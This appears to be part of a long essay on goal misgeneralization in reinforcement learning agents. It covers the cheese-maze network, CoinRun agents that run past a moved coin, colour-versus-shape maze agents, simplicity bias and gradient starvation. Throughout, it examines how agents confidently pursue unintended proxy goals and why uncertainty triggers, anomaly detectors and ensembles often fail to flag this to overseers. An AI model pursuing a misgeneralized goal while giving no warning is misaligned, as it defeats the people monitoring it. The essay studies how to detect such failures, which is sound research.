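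A commenter on the blog post raised a similar doubt, asking why the channels should count as motivation and not simply as a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that motivation has to be built from parts that don't look like motivation on their own, and that he meant the whole circuit that draws the mouse toward the cheese. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't help someone detect a conflict. In the two-drive model, an observer needs to know the strength of each push. The 11 channels give the location of the cheese, and the network may represent that location accurately without moving the mouse toward it.

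*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), a follow-up on the same network, found that the network could represent the cheese even when the cheese didn't affect the mouse's movements. The study trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the network's activations whether there was cheese in an empty 15×15 maze. The probes were perfect at most layers, wherever the mouse was, and about 90% accurate at the layer that outputs the action. But the cheese changed the mouse's movements only when the mouse was near it. The later layers responded strongly to cheese next to the mouse, and the response had mostly faded by about four squares away on the diagonal. An alarm that went off whenever the network represented both the cheese and the corner would therefore go off almost all the time, including when only one of them influenced the next move.

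The corner drive is harder to locate. The team built a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with an altered version in which the mouse could get farther up. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. When they added it and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared. This is some evidence that the network handles the two goals separately enough for a researcher to adjust one without disturbing the other, but researchers are still far from being able to measure the strength of each goal and compare them.

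### A channel that means "go up"

Another follow-up in 2023 started with the last layer before the part of the network that chooses the action. It used two mazes that were identical except for one wall, which made the way to the cheese up in one and right in the other. The activations in channel 121 differed sharply between the two mazes. In mazes like those from training, when this channel's activations had a high total, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up.

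The researchers then collected mazes in which the mouse stood on the decision square and channel 121 was highly active. When the cheese was in the training region, the mouse went up, which was nearly always the way to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but that route usually led to the corner. A second channel was linked to moving right in the same way. In unfamiliar mazes where this channel was highly active, the mouse went right 98% of the time, although right was the way to the cheese in only 33% of the mazes.

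To test whether channel 121 causes the upward moves, the researchers set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This result shows that the channel pushes the mouse upward and that the push is often a mistake. It doesn't show that removing the channel repairs the network, because the mazes were chosen so that going up would rarely help.

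In the mazes where channel 121 is highly active, the mouse is about as decisive when heading away from the cheese as when heading toward it, which is discouraging for anyone hoping for a warning. However, the study selected those mazes for a strong "up" signal, so the 95% figure doesn't cover decision squares where the signals are weaker or more mixed.

Near the output, the network seems to have channels for directions rather than goals, which is also a problem for the two-drive reading. A cheese drive and a corner drive may compete earlier in the network, with the winner activating "up". Alternatively, a single mechanism for finding the way to the cheese may work well in the training region and give the wrong answer elsewhere. In that case the mouse would be making a mistake about the route, and there would be no second drive. The study leans toward competition, suggesting that many components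 each push for an action and the larger total wins, with some components pointing to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in another. It also suggests that the network may have learned to go to the corner first and to the cheese later, and that training stopped before the older habit had gone. Neither idea has been tested directly.

### What an observer would see

The mouse usually travels to the cheese or to the top right of the maze. Very rarely, it gets stuck elsewhere. In a usual run, it does not hover partway, as the hungry rat did in the alley.

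The mouse seems to behave more like the animal with food at both ends of a line, which quickly settles on one end. The cheese and the corner both attract the mouse, and the cheese has more influence the closer the mouse is to it. Peli and Alex suspected that the mouse's priorities change with its position in the maze, but they hadn't established this. Such a change could make the mouse commit to one goal as easily as it could make it turn back.

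In a typical maze, the choice at the fork may be quite uncertain, even though the mouse walks on without obvious hesitation. The published median probability of stepping toward the cheese, before any interference with the network, was 0.81. If all the remaining probability went to the corner route, a decision square with that value would have an action entropy of 0.70 bits, and two independent draws would differ 31% of the time.

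However, the team ran each maze only once, so the 5,239 runs can't show how uncertain the outcome was in any particular maze. The overall success rate of 71.4% could mean that the mouse had a 71.4% chance of reaching the cheese in every maze, in which case the entropy of the outcome would be 0.86 bits in each. It could also mean that the mouse was certain to reach the cheese in 71.4% of mazes and certain to miss it in the rest, in which case the entropy would be zero in all of them. The regression rules out the first possibility and the median of 0.81 doesn't fit the second, so the truth is somewhere in between.

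None of these studies reports the entropy at decision squares or counts how often the mouse turns back. Both would be easy to measure, since the network is small and the team released its code and data. Until someone measures them, this case shows only that researchers who expected competing goals and watched many runs described the mouse as heading for one place or another, which isn't enough to show that the conflict is invisible.

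The team's main way of displaying behaviour would also miss some conflicts. On each square of the maze, they draw an arrow whose horizontal part is the probability of going right minus the probability of going left, and whose vertical part is the probability of going up minus the probability of going down. An arrow of zero length could mean that the mouse is certain to stay still (an entropy of 0 bits), evenly split between left and right (1 bit), or evenly split among all five actions (2.3 bits). Turner and colleagues note that an arrow leaves out some of the information in the probabilities, though they found it good enough for judging behaviour by eye.

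An entropy measurement would also need a baseline. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* found that in the middle of an empty maze with no cheese, the mouse had no clear preferred direction. It went for the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. Competition between the two goals can't explain this apparent indecision, because there was no cheese. A fair test would need to compare the entropy at decision squares with the entropy at ordinary junctions in mazes without cheese, to see whether it is higher when the two goals disagree.

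The same experiment suggests that "go to the corner" poorly describes what the network learned, and the original team had already reached a similar conclusion. They had expected a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and at first they treated mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. In one of these, the mouse stopped well below the top-right region and stayed there. Turner and colleagues later said it was a mistake to treat such mazes as exceptions, and wrote that the agent's goals are richer than "get cheese" plus "go to the top right". They still think it has some kind of top-right goal. A conflict detector built to compare cheese with corner would miss a conflict involving a third tendency that nobody had named. The regression is also harder to interpret, because it predicts only whether the mouse reaches the cheese, so a run that ended somewhere strange counts the same as one that ended in the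 corner.

### Whether the network is too small

In the comments on Peli and Alex's analysis, one reader objected that the network was too weak to support many conclusions about smarter agents. The reader argued that a stronger learner would look more like a plain cheese-finder and the mixed behaviour would disappear. The reader offered even odds that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes.

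Turner answered that the network was strong enough for its task. It got the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer. Another member of the team had trained new networks with the same design and seen similar behaviour. Even the network trained with cheese placed anywhere in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised if DreamerV3 passed 90%. Neither of them reported running the experiment.

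Another commenter thought the task's simplicity was a bigger problem than the network's size, and this seems the better objection. The cheese was always in one part of the maze during training, so a habit of going there didn't hurt the network's performance. Turner thought there was a good chance scattering the training cheese over 25 random squares would produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker. If so, the second drive came from a gap in the training data, and the network's small size had little to do with it. Larger systems can have gaps like that too, but we can't tell from the maze how many drives they would end up with.

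The network's lack of memory also limits the case. The network can't detect that the mouse has just changed direction, and any uncertainty in its activations at the decision square is gone one step later unless the new image produces it again.

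## A game-playing agent that asked for help too late

The maze studies did not measure whether the network became less certain when its goals conflicted. A 2024 experiment with the video game CoinRun measured a misgeneralizing agent's uncertainty at every step and used it to decide when to call in an expert. This is the most direct test so far of whether such an agent gives a usable warning.

### The coin by the wall

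In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters, buzzsaws and pits of lava to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns the only reward and ends the level. The game builds each level at random, so the agent can't memorise a route and has to learn to recognise the hazards. In the standard version, though, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the standard version and then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

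The researchers tested how literally the agent followed this rule by letting it walk through the wall at the end of the level. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The agent also produces a value estimate, a running prediction of future reward that guides training but doesn't choose the actions. In a typical run, this estimate peaked just before the wall, so the agent walked away from the place where it predicted the most reward.

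An alarm based on a falling value estimate might therefore have gone off, but only at the wall. It would have missed the coin, because in 950 images from different stages of a level, the estimate was about the same whether or not a coin was visible.

### An alarm based on uncertainty

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on standard levels and another on levels with moved coins. Both learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that Langosco and colleagues had also used. The second agent stood in for an expert human supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second chose only its next action. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 different levels with moved coins.

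They expected an agent in an unfamiliar situation to be unsure what to do and to spread its probability over several actions. They tried five triggers based on this idea. The agent asked for help when one of these was low:

- the probability of its most likely action
- the logit of its most likely action
- the probability of the action it had actually drawn
- the logit of the action it had actually drawn

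The fifth trigger was high action entropy.

"Low" and "high" were relative to training. At a setting of 20, for example, the agent asked for help whenever its top probability would have ranked among the lowest 20% from its training steps. An agent that asks more often gets more expert help, so the researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking.

In the levels with moved coins, a setting of 20 made the agent ask on very close to 20% of steps, and other settings matched similarly. If moving the coin had made the agent generally less certain, it should have asked noticeably more often. By this measure, it was about as certain when pursuing the wrong goal as it had been in training. But a rise in one part of the level and a fall in another could cancel out in the overall rate, so it also matters when the agent asked.

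The agent asked for help mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. That would be surprising in an agent like the one Langosco and colleagues studied, which has no memory and responds only to the current image.

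A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the agent reached the coin by the wall, so it had almost no practice at choosing actions there without a coin. The wall also blocked the one thing the agent had learned to do. An agent with a single drive can look unsettled when it can't act on that drive, like the hens that paced in front of a blocked food dispenser.

Even this late help raised the agent's score. All five triggers did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. A missed coin stays where it is, so the expert can still lead the agent back to it. A late request would help much less if the mistake were irreversible.

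Two of the triggers used logits, the raw scores before the softmax, which carry information that the probabilities lack. In the two-drive model, the highest logit is 50 for opposing pushes of 50 and 45, and 5 for a single push of 5. But the trigger treats a high logit as confidence, so a system with two strong, conflicting drives would ask for help less often than one with a single weak drive.

### Asking at random worked better

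Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect unfamiliar observations directly with Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to pack familiar observations into the smallest sphere it can. A new observation counts as more anomalous the farther it lands from the centre. One version received the raw image, and another received the agent's features (the activations in the second-to-last layer of its network).

The anomaly detector that used raw images barely beat the uncertainty triggers, perhaps because a coin takes up only a few pixels. The one that used the agent's features did better. But neither beat an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Random asking did about as well as the anomaly detectors and clearly better than the five uncertainty triggers.

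The likely reason is timing. Suppose a level takes 100 steps and the agent is near the coin for 20 of them. If it asks at random on 10% of steps, it has an 88% chance of asking at least once near the coin, but it has no chance of doing so if it saves all ten requests for the wall.

Timing may also explain why the detector using the agent's features did fairly well. It requested help throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between its requests and a coin appearing in the middle.

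### Whether the agent represented the coin

To find out how good a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more triggers directly on the levels with moved coins. At each step, these triggers chose between the agent's action and the expert's. Developers usually couldn't train a trigger this way, because they would need access to the unfamiliar situation in advance. Both triggers did far better than all the earlier methods and better than the expert playing alone.

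| What the trigger received | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The trigger that received raw images had learned to request help with the coin. The one that received the agent's features tended to request help near ledges, wherever the coin was. Many levels had the coin on a ledge, and the agent often jumped over it, so requesting the expert's help with where to land was a good strategy even for a trigger that couldn't detect coins.

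Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal representations don't capture the coin. If they are right, the coin can't activate a second drive that conflicts with "go right", and the agent would run past the coin as steadily as it runs past the scenery. The maze network, by contrast, does represent its cheese.

However, the researchers inferred this from how the triggers behaved, and didn't train a probe to look for the coin in the agent's activations. The comparison between the two triggers is still decent evidence. Knowing where the coin was clearly helped the trigger that received raw images, so the other would probably have used that information too if the agent's features had made it easy to find. But those features came from a single layer near the output, and an earlier layer could represent the coin without passing the information on.

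Earlier work on a similar agent suggests that this can happen. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article, examined a network trained on standard CoinRun levels and found a coin-detecting feature in the third of its five convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for patterns). The feature contributed to the network's value estimate. The network once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin, and its estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

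When other researchers ran the same network in levels with moved coins, it also ignored the coins and went to the end. A further analysis of such levels found features that responded to coins together with something else, such as a buzzsaw or coloured ground, but none that clearly detected coins alone. The analysis was inconclusive, partly because the levels came from a slightly different version of the game.

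The safest conclusion is therefore narrower than the one Trinh and colleagues draw. An agent trained on standard levels may detect a coin internally, at least when it is in the usual place by the wall, but a coin in the middle of the level has little or no effect on what the agent does.

### Looking for a weak pull toward the coin

The agent could still have a weak drive toward the coin that its drive to go right nearly always overrides. If so, it should get the coin a little more often than an agent that ignores it.

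The 2023 paper *CoinRun* tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that couldn't see anything did almost as well, getting the coin in 55.50% of levels, because coins often lie on the way. At each step, the baseline picked at random from three moves: right, jump right and down-right.

The difference of 3.63 percentage points is probably too large to be due to chance, but it need not come from a pull toward the coin. The trained agent also avoids monsters and lava, so it survives longer and passes more coins. According to the paper, this could plausibly explain the whole difference.

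Making the coin invisible is a fairer comparison, because the agent keeps all its skills and only stops seeing the coin. Shah and colleagues did this with their own CoinRun agent, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes barely changed. This counts against a strong pull toward the coin, but with that many episodes, chance could still hide a difference of about four percentage points.

Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and got a slightly different result. Their agent missed the coin less often than they estimated it would if it ignored the coin. At least some agents may therefore be slightly drawn to the coin.

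If there is a pull toward the coin, it doesn't show where you would most expect it. In one level shown in *CoinRun*, the standard agent has reached the right wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent. It can go no further right, yet it doesn't turn back. This resembles the test Brown proposed for his cat, in which the experimenter removes whatever is blocking a suspected drive. It is a weaker test, though, because the wall stops the agent from moving right without removing its tendency to try.

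*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by applying a formal definition of intention to Shah and colleagues' agents. Roughly, an agent intends to get the coin only if it would stop heading for the end of the level once the coin was guaranteed, for example by being placed directly in front of it. The agent trained on standard levels wouldn't change its behaviour, so it doesn't count as intending to get the coin, whereas an agent trained with coins in varied places would change its behaviour and does count. The analysis assumes that the observers and the agent represent the game in the same way.

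### Giving the agent a reason to care about the coin

Varying the coin's position during training is an easy fix in CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, it learned to get coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. So the standard agent's indifference to the coin came from its training levels, and the network could learn to pursue coins.

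The best CoinRun agents to check for conflict might be those trained with only a few misplaced coins, since they could have learned to pursue the coin while keeping some of the habit of going right. These two studies measured which outcome such agents reached, so we can't tell from them whether the agents were less certain near the coin.

*CoinRun* instead used an algorithm to look for the ambiguity. The paper comes from a company, Aligned AI, whose algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it works. After training on standard levels, the agent collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two possible explanations for the reward, reaching the right end of the level or getting the coin.

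The researchers then used the guesses in two ways. One agent tried to maximise their average and got the coin in 65.42% of levels. For the other, a person could pick the correct guess by looking at two images, one typical of each. After further training on that guess, this agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

The agent that averaged the guesses had two goals by design. *CoinRun* reports how often it got the coin but not whether it hesitated. In the version with a human choice, a person could intervene before the final agent was tested. An algorithm built to find different explanations of the same reward made this possible, whether or not the agent showed any strain.

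### Later work on when to defer

The CoinRun experiment covered only one game and one kind of failure, missing a coin. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), including all four CoinRun researchers, tested many more triggers in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and robot-arm tasks. In each environment, the team trained a novice on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones with an expert available. A trigger decided at every step whether the novice or the expert should act, and each step of expert control carried a penalty.

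They had to choose the triggers' settings without using the expert or the unfamiliar tasks, so they tested the settings with agents they already had. A deliberately undertrained agent stood in for the novice, and the real novice stood in for the expert.

Uncertainty triggers did better here, beating Deep-SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments and coming close to the best achievable performance in a few. In one climbing game, for instance, they left familiar obstacles to the novice and called the expert for new kinds of gap. But no method was best in more than 3 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several.

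The robot-arm tasks were especially hard. In one that involved packing boxes, the best practical triggers scored 0.73, while even the weakest trigger trained directly on the unfamiliar tasks scored 0.83. The gaps were larger in the other four.

Danesh and colleagues also trained triggers on the unfamiliar tasks with different inputs. In 15 of the 19 environments, triggers did better with inputs that included the raw observations than with only the novice's features or action probabilities. The researchers suggest that a novice trained only to act alone doesn't learn useful information about uncertainty that is easy to extract. The earlier CoinRun result showed the same pattern, so it is less likely to be specific to that game, although raw observations helped less in the grid worlds.

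These results are weaker evidence about wrong goals, though, because the unfamiliar levels in the CoinRun part of the benchmark are harder but don't move the coin. The novice mostly needs help because it lacks a skill, which is when you would expect its action probabilities to spread out. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they use different scoring, but uncertainty seems more useful for detecting missing skills than misgeneralized goals.

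Low confidence is still a standard trigger for calling an expert, according to *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), which classifies ways of using experts in training. An agent that is unsure how to cross a gap may well ask for help, but one that crosses the gap confidently on its way past the coin won't.

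## Why one cue can win outright

If the coin was missing from the CoinRun agent's features, the agent had only one drive to act on. Training can also make one cue control an agent's behaviour when a second is available, as a different set of maze agents shows. Their reward had both a colour and a shape, and an agent could have found it by following either.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't rely on position. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to follow either the familiar colour or the familiar shape. Over 102 runs, it went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach it.

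*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a weakness in this test. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased line objects about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. An agent with no preference that always headed for any object it could see would therefore pick the gem about 65% of the time. The tested agent picked it well over 65% of the time, so it probably did favour the gem, but in many runs it could not see both objects to choose between them.

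They built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. A training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes. A typical experiment used 100 agents that differed only in their training seed, which set the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek scored each agent on preference and capability. Preference was how often the agent reached one object before the other. Agents sometimes step on an object by accident on the way to the other, so they counted 80% as a full preference. Capability was the average number of steps the agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

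### An arbitrary choice of channel

Most of the first 100 agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem to the red line, as in the original test. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The agents differed only in their random seeds, so retraining the same system with a different seed could produce the opposite preference.

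This happens because the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and zero in blue. Suppose an agent has learned to find the yellow line through the green channel. In that channel, a green line looks just like the line from training, while the gem has the wrong shape, so the agent goes to the line and appears to choose by shape. An agent that relies on the red channel doesn't detect the green line, so it goes to the gem and appears to choose by colour. Relying on either channel would have earned the full reward in training.

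To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, and the agents split roughly evenly between the two. Their choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to a red line, a fairly strong relationship but weaker than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

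The choice of channel explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel shows the line, and expected them all to generalize in the same way. Given a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the line and about half the gem. The researchers couldn't explain why.

Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, apply the term to data that several hypotheses describe equally well. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can tell them apart by the animal or the background. Formally, they consider all functions whose error on the training distribution is at most ε. When ε is small, these functions give almost the same answers on familiar inputs,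 so the training data can't show which one is right.

### No preference, and no visible trouble

Several of the first 100 agents preferred neither the gem nor the red line but reached an object as efficiently as the others. Many of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested with red and green lines also had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both channels. These agents come closest to having two drives of any in the study.

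An agent that finishes its runs efficiently can't have wavered much, since stepping back and then forward adds two moves to a run that normally takes about four. A little wavering could still go unnoticed, because an agent that accepts either object can save steps by taking the nearer one. The preference score also doesn't show whether such an agent picks at random in each maze or follows a fixed rule, such as going to the nearer object. Either way, an observer sees the agent walk up to an object. Miller's model similarly predicts that an animal between two attractions will soon commit to one.

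The researchers found rarer behaviour when they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test. Two agents had a very strong preference for blue lines, but only one of them lost its capability when choosing between a red line and a green one.

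One of the 512 agents lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines, even though both were correct goals. This looks like a visible conflict, although the study doesn't establish the cause. Hundreds of other agents pursued arbitrary preferences smoothly.

A developer could easily miss such an outlier. If one training run in 512 produces a particular oddity, there is an 82% chance that none of 100 runs will show it.

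### Two cues that always agree

A very small model shows how one cue can come to dominate. Suppose a system has to sort inputs into class A and class B using two cues that always agree in training. For class A the cues have values of 3 and 1, and for class B they have values of −3 and −1. The system multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3w₁ + w₂))).

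This is a linear logistic model. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts them in small steps that reduce the error. If q is the probability the model still gives to the wrong class, each step increases w₁ in proportion to 3q and w₂ in proportion to q, so the first weight is always three times the second. Since the first cue is also three times as large, its contribution to the total, 3w₁, is nine times the second cue's contribution, w₂.

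If training stops when the contributions add up to 5, the strong cue contributes 4.5 and the weak cue 0.5, and the model is 99.3% confident. On an unfamiliar input where the strong cue points to A and the weak cue to B, the total drops to 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, but the model is still 98.2% confident in A. Its action entropy rises only from 0.06 to 0.13 bits.

The result depends on how unequal the cues are. In each row below, the contributions add up to 5, so the model is 99.3% confident when the cues agree.

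| Strengths of the two cues | Contributions | Confidence when the cues conflict | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 and 1 | 3.46 and 1.54 | 87.2% | 0.55 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 95.3% | 0.28 |
| 3 and 1 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 98.2% | 0.13 |

An observer would notice the conflict if the cues were equally strong, but a strength ratio of 2 to 1 already hides most of it. Longer training hides it further. If the contributions in the last row grow to 9 and 1, the model is 99.97% confident when the cues conflict.

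Seeds make no difference in this model, because both weights always start at zero. But the seed can decide which cue wins if the weights start at small random values, the cues are equally strong, and each contribution is the square of its weight, as though the signal passed through the same weight in two successive layers. With small steps, each weight then grows in proportion to its current size, so the two keep their starting ratio. If a seed starts them at 0.03 and 0.01, the contributions again end up 9 to 1, although neither cue was better. Another seed could reverse the order. The maze agents' networks are far more complicated, but they too could rely on either of two equally useful cues, since yellow is as bright in the red channel as in the green.

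### Networks that use only the simplest cue

In the small model, the weak cue keeps some influence, but experiments with larger networks suggest that it can have none. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied how training tends to find simple rules. (This is Harshay Shah's team, not the one that trained the sphere-following agent.) They made images by putting a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, so that either half was enough to distinguish the two classes.

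Four kinds of image-recognition network reached 100% accuracy. Their output scores barely changed when the researchers replaced the vehicles with random ones, but became meaningless when they did the same with the digits. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only vehicles to learn from, so the vehicles weren't too hard to learn.

In experiments on artificial data, a feature counted as simpler if a boundary needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone. Networks relied entirely on a single simple feature even when 249 more complex ones predicted the class just as well. In another test, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and each complex one could give 100%, but the networks still used the simple one and scored about 95%.

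Harshay Shah and colleagues also point out that such a network stays highly confident when the complex features contradict the simple one, so methods that detect unfamiliar inputs from a network's outputs may fail. An internal conflict signal would probably fail too, because this case resembles contributions of 5 and 0 in the two-cue model, where there is no second push to measure.

They found this extreme bias in datasets they had designed to contain one clearly simpler feature, and they conjecture that it extends to ordinary data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say researchers rely on partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They offer a rigorous definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

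### How a strong cue starves a weak one

Gradient starvation is one explanation for why the weaker cue doesn't catch up. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example does very little to make it learn others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed a broader theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

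In the two-cue model, each update is proportional to q, which starts at 50% and falls to about 0.7% by the time the cues' contributions add up to 5. The weak cue then learns about 75 times more slowly than at the start, even though it contributes only 0.5. Trained alone, it would eventually have reached 5.

Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They proved this happens in a simplified setting with two classes, two interacting features and a network wide enough to treat as linear in its parameters.

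The researchers then tested ordinary networks on coloured digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, and colour matched the correct label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A network with standard training got 23.7% of the test images right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When shown colour with no digit, it was completely confident, with an entropy of 0.00.

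A different training penalty, which discourages large logits, raised test accuracy to 68.4%. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that this network still learned to use colour but also learned the digit shapes. Its entropy on colour alone was 0.41. So a single term in the training objective can affect whether a network learns a second drive and how confident it is in the first. However, the researchers used the test conditions to choose their settings, which a developer facing an unknown situation couldn't do.

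A similar pattern appeared when the task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Standard training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on the worst-performing group. A version of the penalty raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2%.

### Whether this holds in larger models

Newer work finds a preference for simple cues in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites evidence of this bias in language models and shows that its strength depends on design choices, especially the function each unit applies to its input. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that the outputs of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa depend on a small subset of their inputs. These models are small or old by current standards, but *Understanding the Implicit Biases of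 Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) concludes from earlier research that larger models seem to add a simplicity bias of their own.

Gradient starvation has a counterpart in transformers. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that grammatical features dominate the updates during training and slow the learning of meaning. The argument depends on the error surface curving much more steeply in the grammatical directions, an assumption the paper supports with measurements. But large language models train for a long time, so they may still learn meaning despite the slowdown.

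More data can also change which cue wins. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest combined description of a rule and the data. A more complex rule takes longer to describe, so it wins only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length it adds. That reduction can grow with the amount of data, until the learner switches from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature.

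If two cues never disagree, though, the complex one predicts the training examples no better than the simple one, however many examples there are. On this account, a larger training set helps only if it contains examples where the cues disagree, such as the few misplaced coins that sharply reduced misgeneralization in CoinRun. Training sets for language models are varied enough to contain exceptions to many shortcuts, but developers can't easily check which shortcuts have none.

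Developers can also give the harder examples more weight. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a language model can often predict the same text from its exact wording, grammar, style or topic. The researchers identified the examples a model learned early and repeated the harder ones more often. The model then learned different features at a more even pace and predicted new text better. They measured general performance, so it is unclear whether the model would become less certain when its cues conflict.

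### Asking several networks

When a single confident network gives no warning, an ensemble might. A developer could train several copies of the network from different seeds and stop whenever they disagree. This could work even if each copy has only one drive, because the conflict would appear between the copies.

Suppose one network has contributions of 4.5 from colour and 0.5 from shape, and another has the reverse. When the cues conflict, each is 98.2% confident in a different answer and has an entropy of 0.13 bits. Their average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. A standard measure of disagreement subtracts the average entropy of the members from the entropy of their average, which gives 0.87 bits here. If both networks followed colour, the measure would be zero.

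Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, found this pattern in groups of three networks. They sorted the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured the training images to match, then tested the networks on zeros. When colour was a reliable enough shortcut, each network's prediction was almost certain, but the three networks disagreed nearly as much as possible. Without a shortcut, their uncertainty was more mixed, and they disagreed completely on few images.

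Zeros belonged to none of the classes, so the experiment shows disagreement about an unfamiliar input, not about a conflict between colour and shape. The plotted measurements also cover only the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence. When a single coloured pixel identified the class in every training image, the networks' predictions began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues note that there may be no conflict if every network learns the same shortcut.

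An ensemble works better the more evenly training runs split between the cues. If half of all runs follow each cue, five networks will all follow the same one about 6% of the time. If 95% of runs follow the same cue, all five will agree 77% of the time. Ensembles should therefore be good at exposing an arbitrary choice, such as red or green, and poor at exposing a strong preference for the simplest cue.

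Experiments support this. In tests by Harshay Shah and colleagues, ensembles of independently trained networks still used none of the complex features. Lee and colleagues explain that each network in an ensemble has the same bias toward simple functions. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) shows the effect on images with misleading tints. Two models that had learned to use the tint scored 17.6% and 13.5% alone, and 16.6% together. Combining the first with a model that used outlines, which scored 57.3% alone, gave 44.3%.

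Researchers dispute what disagreement among an ensemble's members measures. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that it captures the uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, which seems to be most of the uncertainty due to limited data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the training procedure controls how much the members disagree, so disagreement doesn't track gaps in their knowledge. The colour-channel agents fit both accounts, because their disagreement came from the seed but still revealed that the training data had left the goal open. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) fits the second account better. It found that networks trained independently on graph data learned very similar functions and kept agreeing on unfamiliar data even as their errors grew.

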